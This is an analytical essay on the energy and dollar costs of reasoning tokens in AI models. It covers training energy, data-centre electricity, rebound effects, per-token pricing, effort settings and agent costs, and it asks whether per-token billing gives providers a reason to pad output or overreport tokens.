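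Reasoning models also take extra energy to train. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem, so longer attempts use more energy. Morrison and colleagues measured this for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model comes in a reasoning version, Think, and an ordinary version, Instruct. Both start from the same base model and are then trained separately.

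In reinforcement learning, Think processed 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as Instruct's 564 million. Think's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, but it also went through more training steps, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The energy gap was smaller. All the training specific to Think used 98,464 kWh, 17 times the 5,659 kWh for Instruct. Generating the attempts took 87% of the 98,464 kWh. The GPUs that update the model were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for these long attempts to finish.

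The reinforcement learning that used this energy raised scores over the previous stage of training by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Morrison and colleagues didn't test how many of the 10,000 tokens in an average attempt were necessary, and some attempts may have needed their full length to reach an answer.

For a popular model, energy use after release soon exceeds this part of training. The 100 million long queries in Oviedo and colleagues' scenario use about 93,000 kWh, the difference between Think and Instruct, in just over two hours. Developing the entire Olmo 3 family, including experiments and failed runs, took about 12.3 GWh, which is roughly what the whole scenario uses in a week. The largest commercial models surely take far more energy to develop than Olmo 3, so their use would take longer to exceed it. For a model that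 few people use, training may always account for most of the energy.

### Data-centre totals

Data centres use 414 TWh of electricity a year, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots*. Their use grew by 12% a year for five years and then by 17% in 2025. The 414 TWh appears to be the 2024 figure, which would put 2025 at about 485 TWh. The IEA projects about 945 TWh for 2030, according to United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible*.

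A billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, would use 0.62 TWh a year, or 0.15% of the 414 TWh. Ten billion a day would use about 1.5%. The first total is too small for the whole industry, because ChatGPT alone handled 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, according to a figure that Oviedo and colleagues cite. It also leaves out much of the work that agents do. Even so, text chat uses a small part of data centres' electricity. Data centres also train models, generate images and video, store files, and run ordinary websites and business software.

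No one has published a total for the electricity and water used, or the carbon emitted, to generate unnecessary tokens. The extra 1 GWh a day in Oviedo and colleagues' scenario is the energy used by long queries, many of which may need much of their length. Chen and colleagues' figure of about half can't be applied to a data-centre total, because it covers only maths problems that the models solved. Commercial traffic also includes essays, translations, failed attempts and a lot of code, in proportions that companies don't publish.

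A sound estimate would need the number of tokens used for each kind of work, the share that users could do without, and the energy saved by omitting them. Providers have the token counts and could measure the energy saved. Finding the share that users could do without would require experiments on real requests, with people judging whether the shorter answers were as useful.

### The rebound effect

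Even with a reliable estimate of superfluous tokens, we would not know how much electricity removing them would save, because cheaper answers may lead people to ask for more. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose shorter answers halve the energy and price of each request. Total energy use then falls by 30% if people make 40% more requests, stays the same if they make twice as many, and rises by 50% if they make three times as many.

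Recent growth in data centres' electricity use fits the argument, because efficiency gains haven't been enough to stop it. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Garland and Heneghan cite the IEA's finding that electricity use in AI data centres kept rising while the energy needed for a given task fell exceptionally fast.

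That is weaker evidence of rebound than it may seem. Models also became more capable during this period, and companies built them into more products, so use would have grown even if efficiency had not improved. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to know how much people would have used AI if costs had not fallen. Garland and Heneghan calculate that AI serving would have to become 5.3 times as efficient by 2030 to offset growth between two of their scenarios, but they assume that growth and don't claim to have measured rebound. Oviedo and colleagues mention rebound as a risk and leave its size to future research.

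Oviedo and colleagues are more optimistic because past forecasts were often far too high. One forecast in 1999 was that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at about 2%. They also cite a 2015 projection of 8,000 TWh for the world's data centres in 2030, compared with newer estimates of 600 to 800 TWh. The IEA's 945 TWh is above that range. These cases show that efficiency can hold demand well below a simple extrapolation, but not that rebound was small, since lower costs may have caused some of the use that did occur.

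Oviedo and colleagues expect better models, software and hardware to cut the energy per AI query by a factor of 8 to 20. An improvement of only 1.5 to 3 times would reduce energy use in their mixed scenario from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh a day. This calculation assumes a billion queries a day of unchanged length, so it excludes any rebound in use caused by greater efficiency.

Longer reasoning could also be a form of rebound. When tokens become cheaper, a developer can let a model generate more of them for each answer, and some of the extra tokens may be unnecessary. An efficiency gain could then increase the number of wasted tokens even if the number of questions stayed the same.

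The rebound in use from shorter answers is likely to be stronger for automated work than for a person chatting. Shorter answers give someone with a flat monthly subscription no financial reason to ask more, though they might still do so because each answer arrives sooner and takes less time to read. A company that pays by the token has a direct reason to run more requests when each one costs less, and its programs are not limited by human reading time.

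A large rebound would weaken the claim that brevity cuts electricity use, but removing superfluous tokens would still be worthwhile because the same electricity would produce more useful answers.

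## What unnecessary tokens cost the buyer

Outsiders have to estimate how much energy an extra token uses, but developers publish its price. These are list prices for six models in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
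| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and a newer list of Anthropic's cached-input prices. The GPT prices come from OpenAI's rates for enterprise customers.

Output costs five times as much as input for all six models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, list February 2026 prices for eight models from five companies, including Google, and there the ratio runs from 4 to 8. All five companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate. (Lingjiao Chen led this team. Xingyu Chen led the one that studied the sum of 2 and 3.)

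Output costs more than input partly because a server reads input tokens in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time. According to the formula that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, generating one more output token after 5,000 tokens of input uses about 11 times as much energy as reading an input token. Sellers also consider their competitors when they set prices, so the ratio of output to input prices may not match the ratio of costs.

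Cached input is text that the server processed for an earlier request. The server kept the KV cache, so it can skip that part of prefill. OpenAI charges 10% of the usual input price for cached input. Anthropic charges 2.5% or 5% for the models in the table, but it charges more than the usual input price to store the text. For Opus 5.5, storage costs $5 per million tokens for five minutes or $8 for an hour.

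### Reasoning's share of the bill

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both cost $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 2,500 superfluous reasoning tokens cost 5 cents:

**2,500 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.05**

Someone who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice the cost. A company with 10,000 such requests a day would spend $500 a day on unnecessary tokens, or about $180,000 a year.

Wani and colleagues calculated how much of a typical bill goes on reasoning:

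**reasoning's share = cost of reasoning tokens ÷ cost of input, reasoning and visible answer**

Reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning on, and more than 99% in several. The researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers and so benefits if cloud bills look high. But they took most of the token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and used public prices, so others can check the figure. A more serious limitation is that they used benchmarks, where questions and answers are often short and there is little besides reasoning to pay for. Reasoning would be a smaller share of the cost for a lawyer who pastes in a 50-page contract.

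The share of the bill spent on reasoning includes useful tokens as well as waste. If half of the reasoning were superfluous, as hindsight measures suggest for maths problems that models solve, waste would make up about 47% of the median bill.

Reasoning takes up a larger share of the bill at higher effort settings. On GPQA Diamond, it made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's bill at high effort and 85.5% at extra-high effort. If the question and visible answer cost the same at both settings, the total bill rose by about 60%. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

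### Paying for padding again

Padding in the visible answer looks cheap at first. At $20 per million, 300 extra tokens cost 0.6 cents. But the model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the software sends the whole conversation again with each new one. The buyer then pays for the old padding as input. Over the next 20 turns, those 300 tokens become 6,000 input tokens:

| Cost of 300 tokens of padding | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
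|---|---:|---:|
| Generating it once | 0.60 cents | 0.60 cents |
| Reading it 20 times at the full input price | 2.40 cents | 2.40 cents |
| Reading it 20 times at the cached price | 0.12 cents | 0.24 cents |

Without caching, reading the padding costs four times as much as generating it; with caching, reading it costs much less. Anthropic's charge for storing the text adds about 0.14 cents, and the buyer pays it again if the stored copy expires, for example during a long break.

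The cost grows faster if every answer contains padding. In a conversation with 20 answers, the model processes the first answer's padding 19 more times, the second's 18 more times, and so on. If each answer has 300 tokens of padding, this adds 57,000 input tokens, which cost 22.8 cents at $4 per million. Generating the padding costs 12 cents. With cached input at $0.20 per million, those input tokens cost only about 1.1 cents.

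Buyers often pay for hidden reasoning only once, because the software may not send it back to the model. Wani and colleagues point out that when an agent's software keeps the reasoning or other working notes, each step's output becomes input to all the later steps, so the buyer pays for it again. It also takes up space that instructions and evidence could have used.

### When the lower price leads to the higher bill

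Practitioners told Chen and colleagues that they often compare models by list price. To test this method, the researchers gave eight models the same tasks and added up the costs. They defined list price as input price plus output price. In the study's May 2026 revision, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons between two models. Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4 across all the tasks, although its list price was 80% lower.

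The figure was 21.8%, or 55 of 252 comparisons, in the first version, published in March. That version covered nine tasks, and the revision covers 12, including work by agents. Agents probably help explain the increase, because they can differ in how many times they call a model as well as how much the model writes each time.

In the first version, GPT-5.2's price per output token was 4.7 times Gemini 3 Flash's, so Gemini costs more once it generates more than about 4.7 times as many tokens. On one AIME problem, the two models used a similar method, got the right answer and wrote fewer than 600 visible tokens each. Before answering, GPT-5.2 generated 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini generated 11,749. GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents and Gemini's cost 3.7 cents.

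Reasoning tokens account for most of the reversals. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without them, the average number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per task. But some of this comes from the settings the researchers chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model they ran without extended reasoning. By the costs they list, it was involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without Haiku, the first version's figure would be 30 reversals in 189 comparisons, or 16%. The largest reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku, was also partly a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

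The study compares costs without adjusting for accuracy. A model that cost more to run may have answered more questions correctly, and if so, some of its extra reasoning was worth paying for.

Bills also vary when the model and question stay the same. Chen and colleagues gave each AIME problem to three models six times. The longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. A buyer who tries two models on one question therefore learns little about which is cheaper. Finding out takes a larger sample of the buyer's own work.

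### What a higher effort setting buys

A buyer has to choose an effort level before knowing how much reasoning a task needs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning effort as a credence good, an economist's term for something whose value buyers can't easily judge even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

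The researchers tested eight models on maths, science and two sets of agent tasks. (Several of the researchers work for Together AI, which sells access to open models.) On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Other increases were much smaller. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5.

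The extra spending on these tasks did not lead to more success, but that was clear only afterwards. Sun and colleagues also let models choose an effort level from the task description, which gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

Models sometimes solved fewer tasks at higher effort. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This is weak evidence that more effort does harm, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would produce.

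Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, studied a single setting more closely. Moon gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems from AIME 2026, with five requests per problem that asked for high effort and five that left the effort setting blank:

| | High effort requested | Setting left blank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Average cost per request | 8.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
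| Median cost per request | 4.2 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Cost per correct answer | 8.7 cents | 7.7 cents |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average cost runs from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The interval for accuracy runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement.

These results don't show what a buyer would gain or lose by moving from high effort to low. According to the documentation that Moon cites, a blank setting also means high effort, so the two kinds of request should have worked the same way. The medians are nearly equal, which suggests that a few very expensive requests caused most of the gap in cost. Moon also sent the explicit request first each time, so the order may have affected the results.

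Reasoning can be worth its price. In one example, high-effort requests on the same problem cost between 0.06 and 39 cents. The cheap ones got wrong answers, and the most expensive one got the right answer. A buyer looking only at the bills would have wrongly judged the most expensive request wasteful.

Whether more effort is worth buying depends on the cost of a mistake. If higher effort adds 5 cents to the bill and lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, it is worth buying when a mistake costs more than $2.50. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) made a similar calculation for difficult maths questions and found that reasoning models were, on average, the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. When it added a charge for waiting of up to $5 a minute, reasoning models generally did better only if a mistake cost more than $10. Models and prices have changed since then, but many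 mistakes at work cost far more than either amount.

Waiting can also cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues value the user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage:

**full cost = bill + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)**

At 50 tokens a second, the 2,500 unnecessary tokens in the earlier example take 50 seconds to generate. By this formula, the delay costs 47 cents, compared with 5 cents for the tokens. This assumes the user does nothing else while waiting. Someone who answers email while an agent works loses much less.

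### Where an agent's money goes

Each of an agent's calls to a model includes the instructions and the results of earlier steps. Most of the tokens are therefore input, which makes the output look unimportant. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, shows that this is misleading. Smékal ran the open model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks, with 12 versions of each task's description and three effort levels:

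| | Share of tokens, low effort | Share of spending, low effort | Share of tokens, maximum effort | Share of spending, maximum effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that an output token cost about five times as much as a new input token and 50 times as much as a cached one. At low effort, removing a fifth of the output would reduce the number of tokens by only 0.7% but the bill by nearly 11%. It would also save a little more because the model would have less text to read at later steps.

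The result depends heavily on caching. If the buyer had paid the full input price for all the agent's input, the low-effort bill would have been more than three times as large, and output would have made up only about 16% of it. Reducing input therefore saves more money when caching is poor.

Taking fewer turns saves even more, because the model rereads the earlier text on each turn (one call to the model). Suppose every turn adds the same amount of text. If the agent takes a fifth fewer turns, output and new input fall by a fifth. Cached input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so it falls by about 36%. If each type of token accounts for the same share of spending as at low effort, the bill falls by about 24%.

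Cutting reasoning can raise the total cost if the agent then needs more turns. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, including with reasoning off, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. The tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, because the extra input cost more than the missing reasoning saved.

Setting the effort too high can also add turns. On the SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. The number of calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and extra input accounted for 43 of the additional 97 cents, which a buyer could not have predicted from the price per output token.

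Smékal found a similar increase with Kimi K3, from an average of 12 cents per run at low effort to 56 cents at maximum effort. On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs, so extra effort usually could not help much. But when the description of one task consisted only of a failed test's output, the agent solved it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at the higher levels.

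Cutting the agent's instructions from a full task description to a brief statement of what the user needed raised the cost by about 30%, probably because the agent had to work out the missing details. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only five tasks, and the 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%. All of these results come from one model and one set of prices, so another agent could divide its spending quite differently.

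### Managing the bills in 2026

Sun and colleagues describe the cost of running models as a central concern. Businesses could reduce it in several ways in 2026, some of which leave the model's output unchanged. Caching lowers the price of repeated input, and Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which suits work that can wait. An unnecessary token in a batch costs half as much, but the model still generates it.

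A business can also start at low effort and pay for more only when the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the model tried each task at its lowest reasoning level and retried at its highest if the answer was wrong. Counting the cost of both attempts, the median saving compared with always using the highest level was 25% on AIME, 41% on GPQA and 15% on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Success rates were at least as high on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, they rose for all eight models, but only four models became cheaper to run.

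This comparison favours the method in two ways. The method gives a failed task a second attempt, whereas a model that starts at the highest level gets only one. The researchers also used each benchmark's own marking to decide when to try again, but a business asking a model a science question wouldn't have the correct answer to check against. The method is more practical in programming, where automated tests can catch many failures, but not all.

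A trial run can help a business set a budget. Smékal predicted the cost of a new task under different descriptions and effort levels from the pattern of costs in four other tasks. The typical error was 161% without a trial run and 36% after one, which cost 11 cents. A prediction made after one run is accurate enough to identify a setting that costs five times as much as another, but not to choose between two settings with similar costs.

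Lower prices have helped too, though the saving depends on the model. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when OpenAI released it in 2023. GPT-6 Sol costs $10, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the company's most capable model, costs $50. Buyers who always want the best model have therefore seen only a modest fall in price, while those content with GPT-6 Sol pay a sixth of what GPT-4 cost.

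Longer outputs can cancel even a large fall in the price per token. A 300-token answer from GPT-4 cost 1.8 cents. If GPT-6 Sol generates 2,500 reasoning tokens and then a 300-token answer, the output costs 2.8 cents, over 50% more, though the answer may well be better.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the per-token price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and attributes the change to competition from DeepSeek-R1. Even at the lower price, a reasoning model costs more per answer than another model if it generates at least twice as many tokens.

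Developers can lower the cost per task without cutting prices by making models less wordy. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Astra charges $50 per million output tokens, so its output for a task would cost the same as that of a model at $20 per million if it needed 40% as many tokens. Buyers would have to check OpenAI's claim on their own work, since OpenAI sells the model.

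A company's total spending also depends on how much work it gives to models:

**total bill = average price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks**

If the average price per token halves while tokens per task double and the number of tasks rises by 50%, a company pays 50% more. List prices cover only the first of these three quantities, and benchmark tests give some idea of the second. Published prices show that some capable models became much cheaper per token, but researchers would need businesses' own records of how many tasks they ran and what they paid to find out whether falling prices have offset rising use.

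## Whether charging by the token rewards verbosity

What a buyer spends on unnecessary tokens is revenue for the seller. Per-token pricing might therefore give companies a reason to keep their models wordy, or at least little reason to make them brief. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, set out the argument formally. In their account, what a provider gains from an answer depends on how many tokens it reports:

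**gain = price per token × tokens reported − cost of generating the answer − cost of any misreporting**

The first term is proportional to the reported length, so a provider that reports 10% more tokens collects 10% more. The cost of generating the answer doesn't depend on the number reported. The buyer sees the finished text and a token count, but not how the provider produced them. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party can profit at another's expense through actions the other can't observe.

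Velasco and colleagues write about false token counts. But a provider also earns more when its model actually generates more tokens, and the buyer has as much trouble judging whether those were needed. A bill for 3,000 reasoning tokens doesn't show whether 1,000 would have been enough.

Velasco and colleagues argue that competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport tokens. Suppose one provider charges $10 per million tokens and reports honestly, while another offers the same model at $8 and reports 1.25 times as many tokens. Both collect the same amount for each answer, but the second looks 20% cheaper and attracts more customers. This works only if buyers choose by list price, because comparing the two bills would show no saving. Some buyers do choose by list price, as practitioners told Lingjiao Chen's team in its study of list prices and actual costs.

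Revenue per answer is only part of the calculation, however. A seller whose answers become more expensive may sell fewer of them.

### When longer output raises profit

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. A seller charges a price *p* per token, pays a cost *c* to generate it, and uses *T* tokens per task. Buyers bring *Q* tasks, and *Q* depends on what they pay for each one, which is *p* × *T*:

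**profit = (*p* − *c*) × *T* × *Q*(*pT*)**

Longer output increases *T* but reduces *Q*. The balance depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the number of tasks falls when the cost per task rises by 1%. Differentiating profit with respect to *T* gives (*p* − *c*) × (*Q* + *pT* × *Q*′), where *Q*′ is the slope of demand. Since ε = −*pT* × *Q*′ ÷ *Q*, this simplifies to:

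**change in profit for each token added per task = (*p* − *c*) × *Q* × (1 − ε)**

If each token sells for more than it costs, longer output raises the seller's profit only while ε, the percentage drop in tasks for each 1% increase in output per task, is below 1. For example, if output per task grows by 10% and buyers bring 5% fewer tasks, the seller sells 4.5% more tokens. If they bring 15% fewer, it sells 6.5% fewer tokens and earns less than before.

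The relevant elasticity is that of a single seller's customers. Few companies would give up language models altogether because their bills rose by 10%, but many could move some of their work to a rival. Sellers can estimate this elasticity from their own sales records, which outsiders don't have.

A seller that has already set the most profitable price has no reason to pad its output. A 1% higher price and 1% more tokens add the same amount to the buyer's bill, but the higher price is better for the seller because it requires no extra computation. If *p* is the price per token and *c* is the cost, setting the derivative of profit with respect to *p* to zero gives an elasticity of demand of ε = *p* ÷ (*p* − *c*), which is always above 1. With a price of $20 per million tokens and a cost of $5, ε would be 1.33, and making output 10% longer would cut profit by about 3.3%.

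Padding therefore makes sense for a seller only when something stops it from raising its list price. The most plausible obstacle is that buyers watch list prices more closely than output length. Longer output then works as a price rise that few buyers notice. The increase does show up in their bills, but the cost of a task varies so much between runs that a buyer with a small workload could easily miss a rise of 10%.

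Length can also affect demand directly. Longer answers take more time to arrive, which drives some buyers away even if they don't notice the cost. If a 1% increase in length loses a further η% of tasks because of the delay, lengthening answers pays only while ε + η is below 1. Length may also raise demand among buyers who take it as a sign of quality, as human raters often do.

### Full servers and flat subscriptions

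The formula applies only if the seller has spare capacity. If its servers are generating and selling as many tokens as they can, padding answers doesn't increase its revenue. A seller that can generate a billion tokens a day and charges $20 per million earns $20,000 a day, whether it completes 500,000 tasks of 2,000 tokens or 250,000 tasks of 4,000 tokens. In practice it would probably earn less from the longer tasks, because a full server generates fewer tokens per second when outputs are long.

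When capacity is short, a seller can even earn more from shorter outputs. If enough buyers will pay 6 cents for a task, the seller can charge $30 per million tokens when the task takes 2,000 tokens, but only $15 when it takes 4,000. For a seller that can produce a billion tokens a day, daily revenue would be $30,000 with the shorter output and $15,000 with the longer.

Under a flat subscription, padding loses the company money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks for 600 answers of 2,000 tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, generating them costs the company $6. Doubling their length would cost another $6 without adding revenue.

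Usage limits complicate this a little. Longer answers use up a token-based limit sooner, which may push some people towards a more expensive plan but also annoys subscribers who have to stop work. Anthropic raised the five-hour limits for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. Higher limits are easier to afford if the new model needs fewer tokens or each token costs less to generate.

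Many developers sell the same model both by subscription and by the token, so their incentive to pad output depends on how much of it goes to each group of buyers. With the same price and cost and an elasticity of 0.5, an extra million tokens for per-token buyers would add $7.50 in profit after allowing for lost sales, while an extra million for subscribers would cost $5. Padding both kinds of output equally would then be profitable only if subscribers used less than 60% of the tokens. A company could reduce this conflict by giving its subscription product different settings from the version it sells by the token.

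### What developers have done

Developers increasingly advertise how few tokens their models need, which they would have little reason to do if buyers looked only at list prices. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, and OpenAI has made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes a market in which developers compete on useful work per dollar as well as on test scores.

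It is harder to tell how many tokens Anthropic's model saves. Input and output prices fell by 20%. If every price had fallen that much, a 40% lower bill would imply a quarter fewer tokens, since 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. But Franzen also reports that the price of reading cached input fell by 60%, from 50 to 20 cents per million tokens. If *x* is the share of the old bill spent on cached input, the price cuts alone have this effect:

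**new bill ÷ old bill = 0.8 × (1 − *x*) + 0.4 × *x* = 0.8 − 0.4 × *x***

In Smékal's low-effort tests of the Kimi K3 agent, cached input made up 27% of spending. At that share, the price cuts would reduce the bill by 31%, and a total saving of 40% would also require about 13% fewer tokens. If cached input made up 50% of spending, the price cuts alone would save 40%.

*Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, cached input makes up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. On such work, the new prices could save 40% even if the model used as many tokens as before. Anthropic says the model uses fewer, but the headline figure doesn't show how many fewer.

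A lower default reasoning effort may also explain part of the saving. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the default fell from high to medium. The site is not a strong source, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* also gives high as the default for Opus 5. If the default did fall, some buyers will use fewer tokens because the model reasons less, not because it wastes less at the same setting. That would still be a real saving if the answers were good enough.

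Digital Matters, drawing on tests by Artificial Analysis, reports that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched the best score of Opus 5 for a little over a fifth of the cost. This is good evidence that the new model can perform as well for less money. But the comparison was with Opus 5 at maximum effort, so a buyer who had been using Opus 5 at its default effort would save less.

At maximum effort, however, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task, 63% more than Opus 5's 73,000, and cost more to run despite its lower prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives 260 million output tokens for the company's whole set of tests, compared with a median of 88 million for similar models. Opus 5.5 also scored higher on those tests than any other model. A developer that wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to allow very long reasoning even if it earns nothing from the extra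 tokens.

Customers who tested Opus 5.5 before its release reported large savings. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one case in which Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 to audit and fix a 200,000-line codebase. At Deloitte, the low effort setting matched higher settings on consulting analysis with half the output. These reports show that large savings are possible on some work, but companies rarely publicise tests in which a new model did worse.

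The token savings reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, depended heavily on the comparison. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, Anthropic said in 2025 that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best coding score with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher with 48% fewer tokens. One tester quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported savings of up to 65%.

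Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) instead compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.1, across a wider set of tests, and found it used 60% more tokens. Both results can be correct. Buyers still paid less than for Opus 4.1, because the two-thirds price cut outweighed the extra tokens.

Using fewer tokens didn't make Opus 4.5 cheaper than its rivals either. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that running the same tests cost $1,498 with Opus 4.5, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro and $859 with GPT-5.1, although Opus 4.5 generated only a little over half as many tokens as each of the other two. A seller can still earn more per task from a brief model by charging more per token, as the profit formula would predict.

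Other launches have raised bills without raising list prices. These figures compare four Claude models with their predecessors:

| New model | Predecessor | List price | Token use | Cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | About −67% | +60% | Lower |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Unchanged | About +30% for the same text | +30% to +40% |
| Sonnet 5, maximum effort | Sonnet 4.6 | Unchanged at regular rates | +40% output | +91% |
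| Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Opus 5 | −20% | +63% | Higher |

The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports the cost increase for Opus 4.7. Much of the increase could come from the model's new way of splitting text into tokens, which raises the price of each word without making the model wordier. But Opus 4.7 was far briefer than Opus 4.6 on OckBench, so whether it costs more depends heavily on the task.

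The rise for Sonnet 5 was larger. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* puts the average cost per task at $2.29, up from about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6, even though both models had regular prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the new model took about three times as many turns on agentic work. Each turn adds input as well as output, which helps explain why the cost rose much faster than the number of output tokens.

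Buyers didn't pay the full increase at first, because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a promotional rate of $2 and $10. The promotion was due to end on 1 September, but Franzen's price list from three weeks later still shows the lower rates. At those rates, a task would cost about $1.53, 27% more than with Sonnet 4.6.

The Decoder sees a pattern of hidden price increases. The higher bills are real, but they don't establish Anthropic's motive. Sonnet 5 scored six points higher than its predecessor, so some of the extra work was probably useful. Anthropic also let buyers choose a lower effort setting. The Decoder also reports tests of Opus 5 by the company Vals.ai, in which the default effort setting, "high", got the best coding score, 89.8%, and the two more expensive settings scored about 88%. Anthropic could have made one of those the default if it were trying to sell as many tokens as possible.

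Some of Anthropic's decisions reduce buyers' control over length. Help Net Security notes that buyers cannot switch off thinking mode in Opus 5.5, so those with very simple requests have to use the low effort setting to limit the reasoning. Mandatory thinking might add to the bill, but it might also prevent errors that would cost more to fix.

There is no good public evidence that a developer has lengthened its model's output to raise revenue, and ordinary training can make output long without any such motive. Proof of a financial motive would probably have to come from inside a company, such as records showing that it rejected an equally good but less wordy version of a model because the company would sell fewer tokens.

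A weaker effect is more plausible. A developer with limited staff has to decide which faults to fix first, and may leave a fault that brings in revenue for longer than one that loses it. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell this delay from ordinary slowness. The delay is less likely when servers are full or many users have subscriptions, because padding then costs the developer money or gains it nothing.

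### False counts and resellers

A provider can increase a bill by making a model generate more tokens or by reporting tokens that it never generated. If a provider charges $20 per million tokens and spends $5 per million to generate them, 1,000 extra tokens add 2 cents to the buyer's bill, of which the provider keeps 1.5. If the provider only reports those tokens without generating them, it keeps the full 2 cents. Generating the extra tokens also uses more electricity, while falsely reporting them does not.

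Buyers have some protection against being overcharged for visible text, because very high token counts look implausible. They can't confirm the exact count from the text alone, since the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. Velasco and colleagues tested how much a provider could overcharge without reporting an implausible count, assuming it also had to disclose the probabilities its model gave to each token. With one small Llama model, the possible overcharge ranged from 0.28% to 11.2%, depending on the settings used to generate the text.

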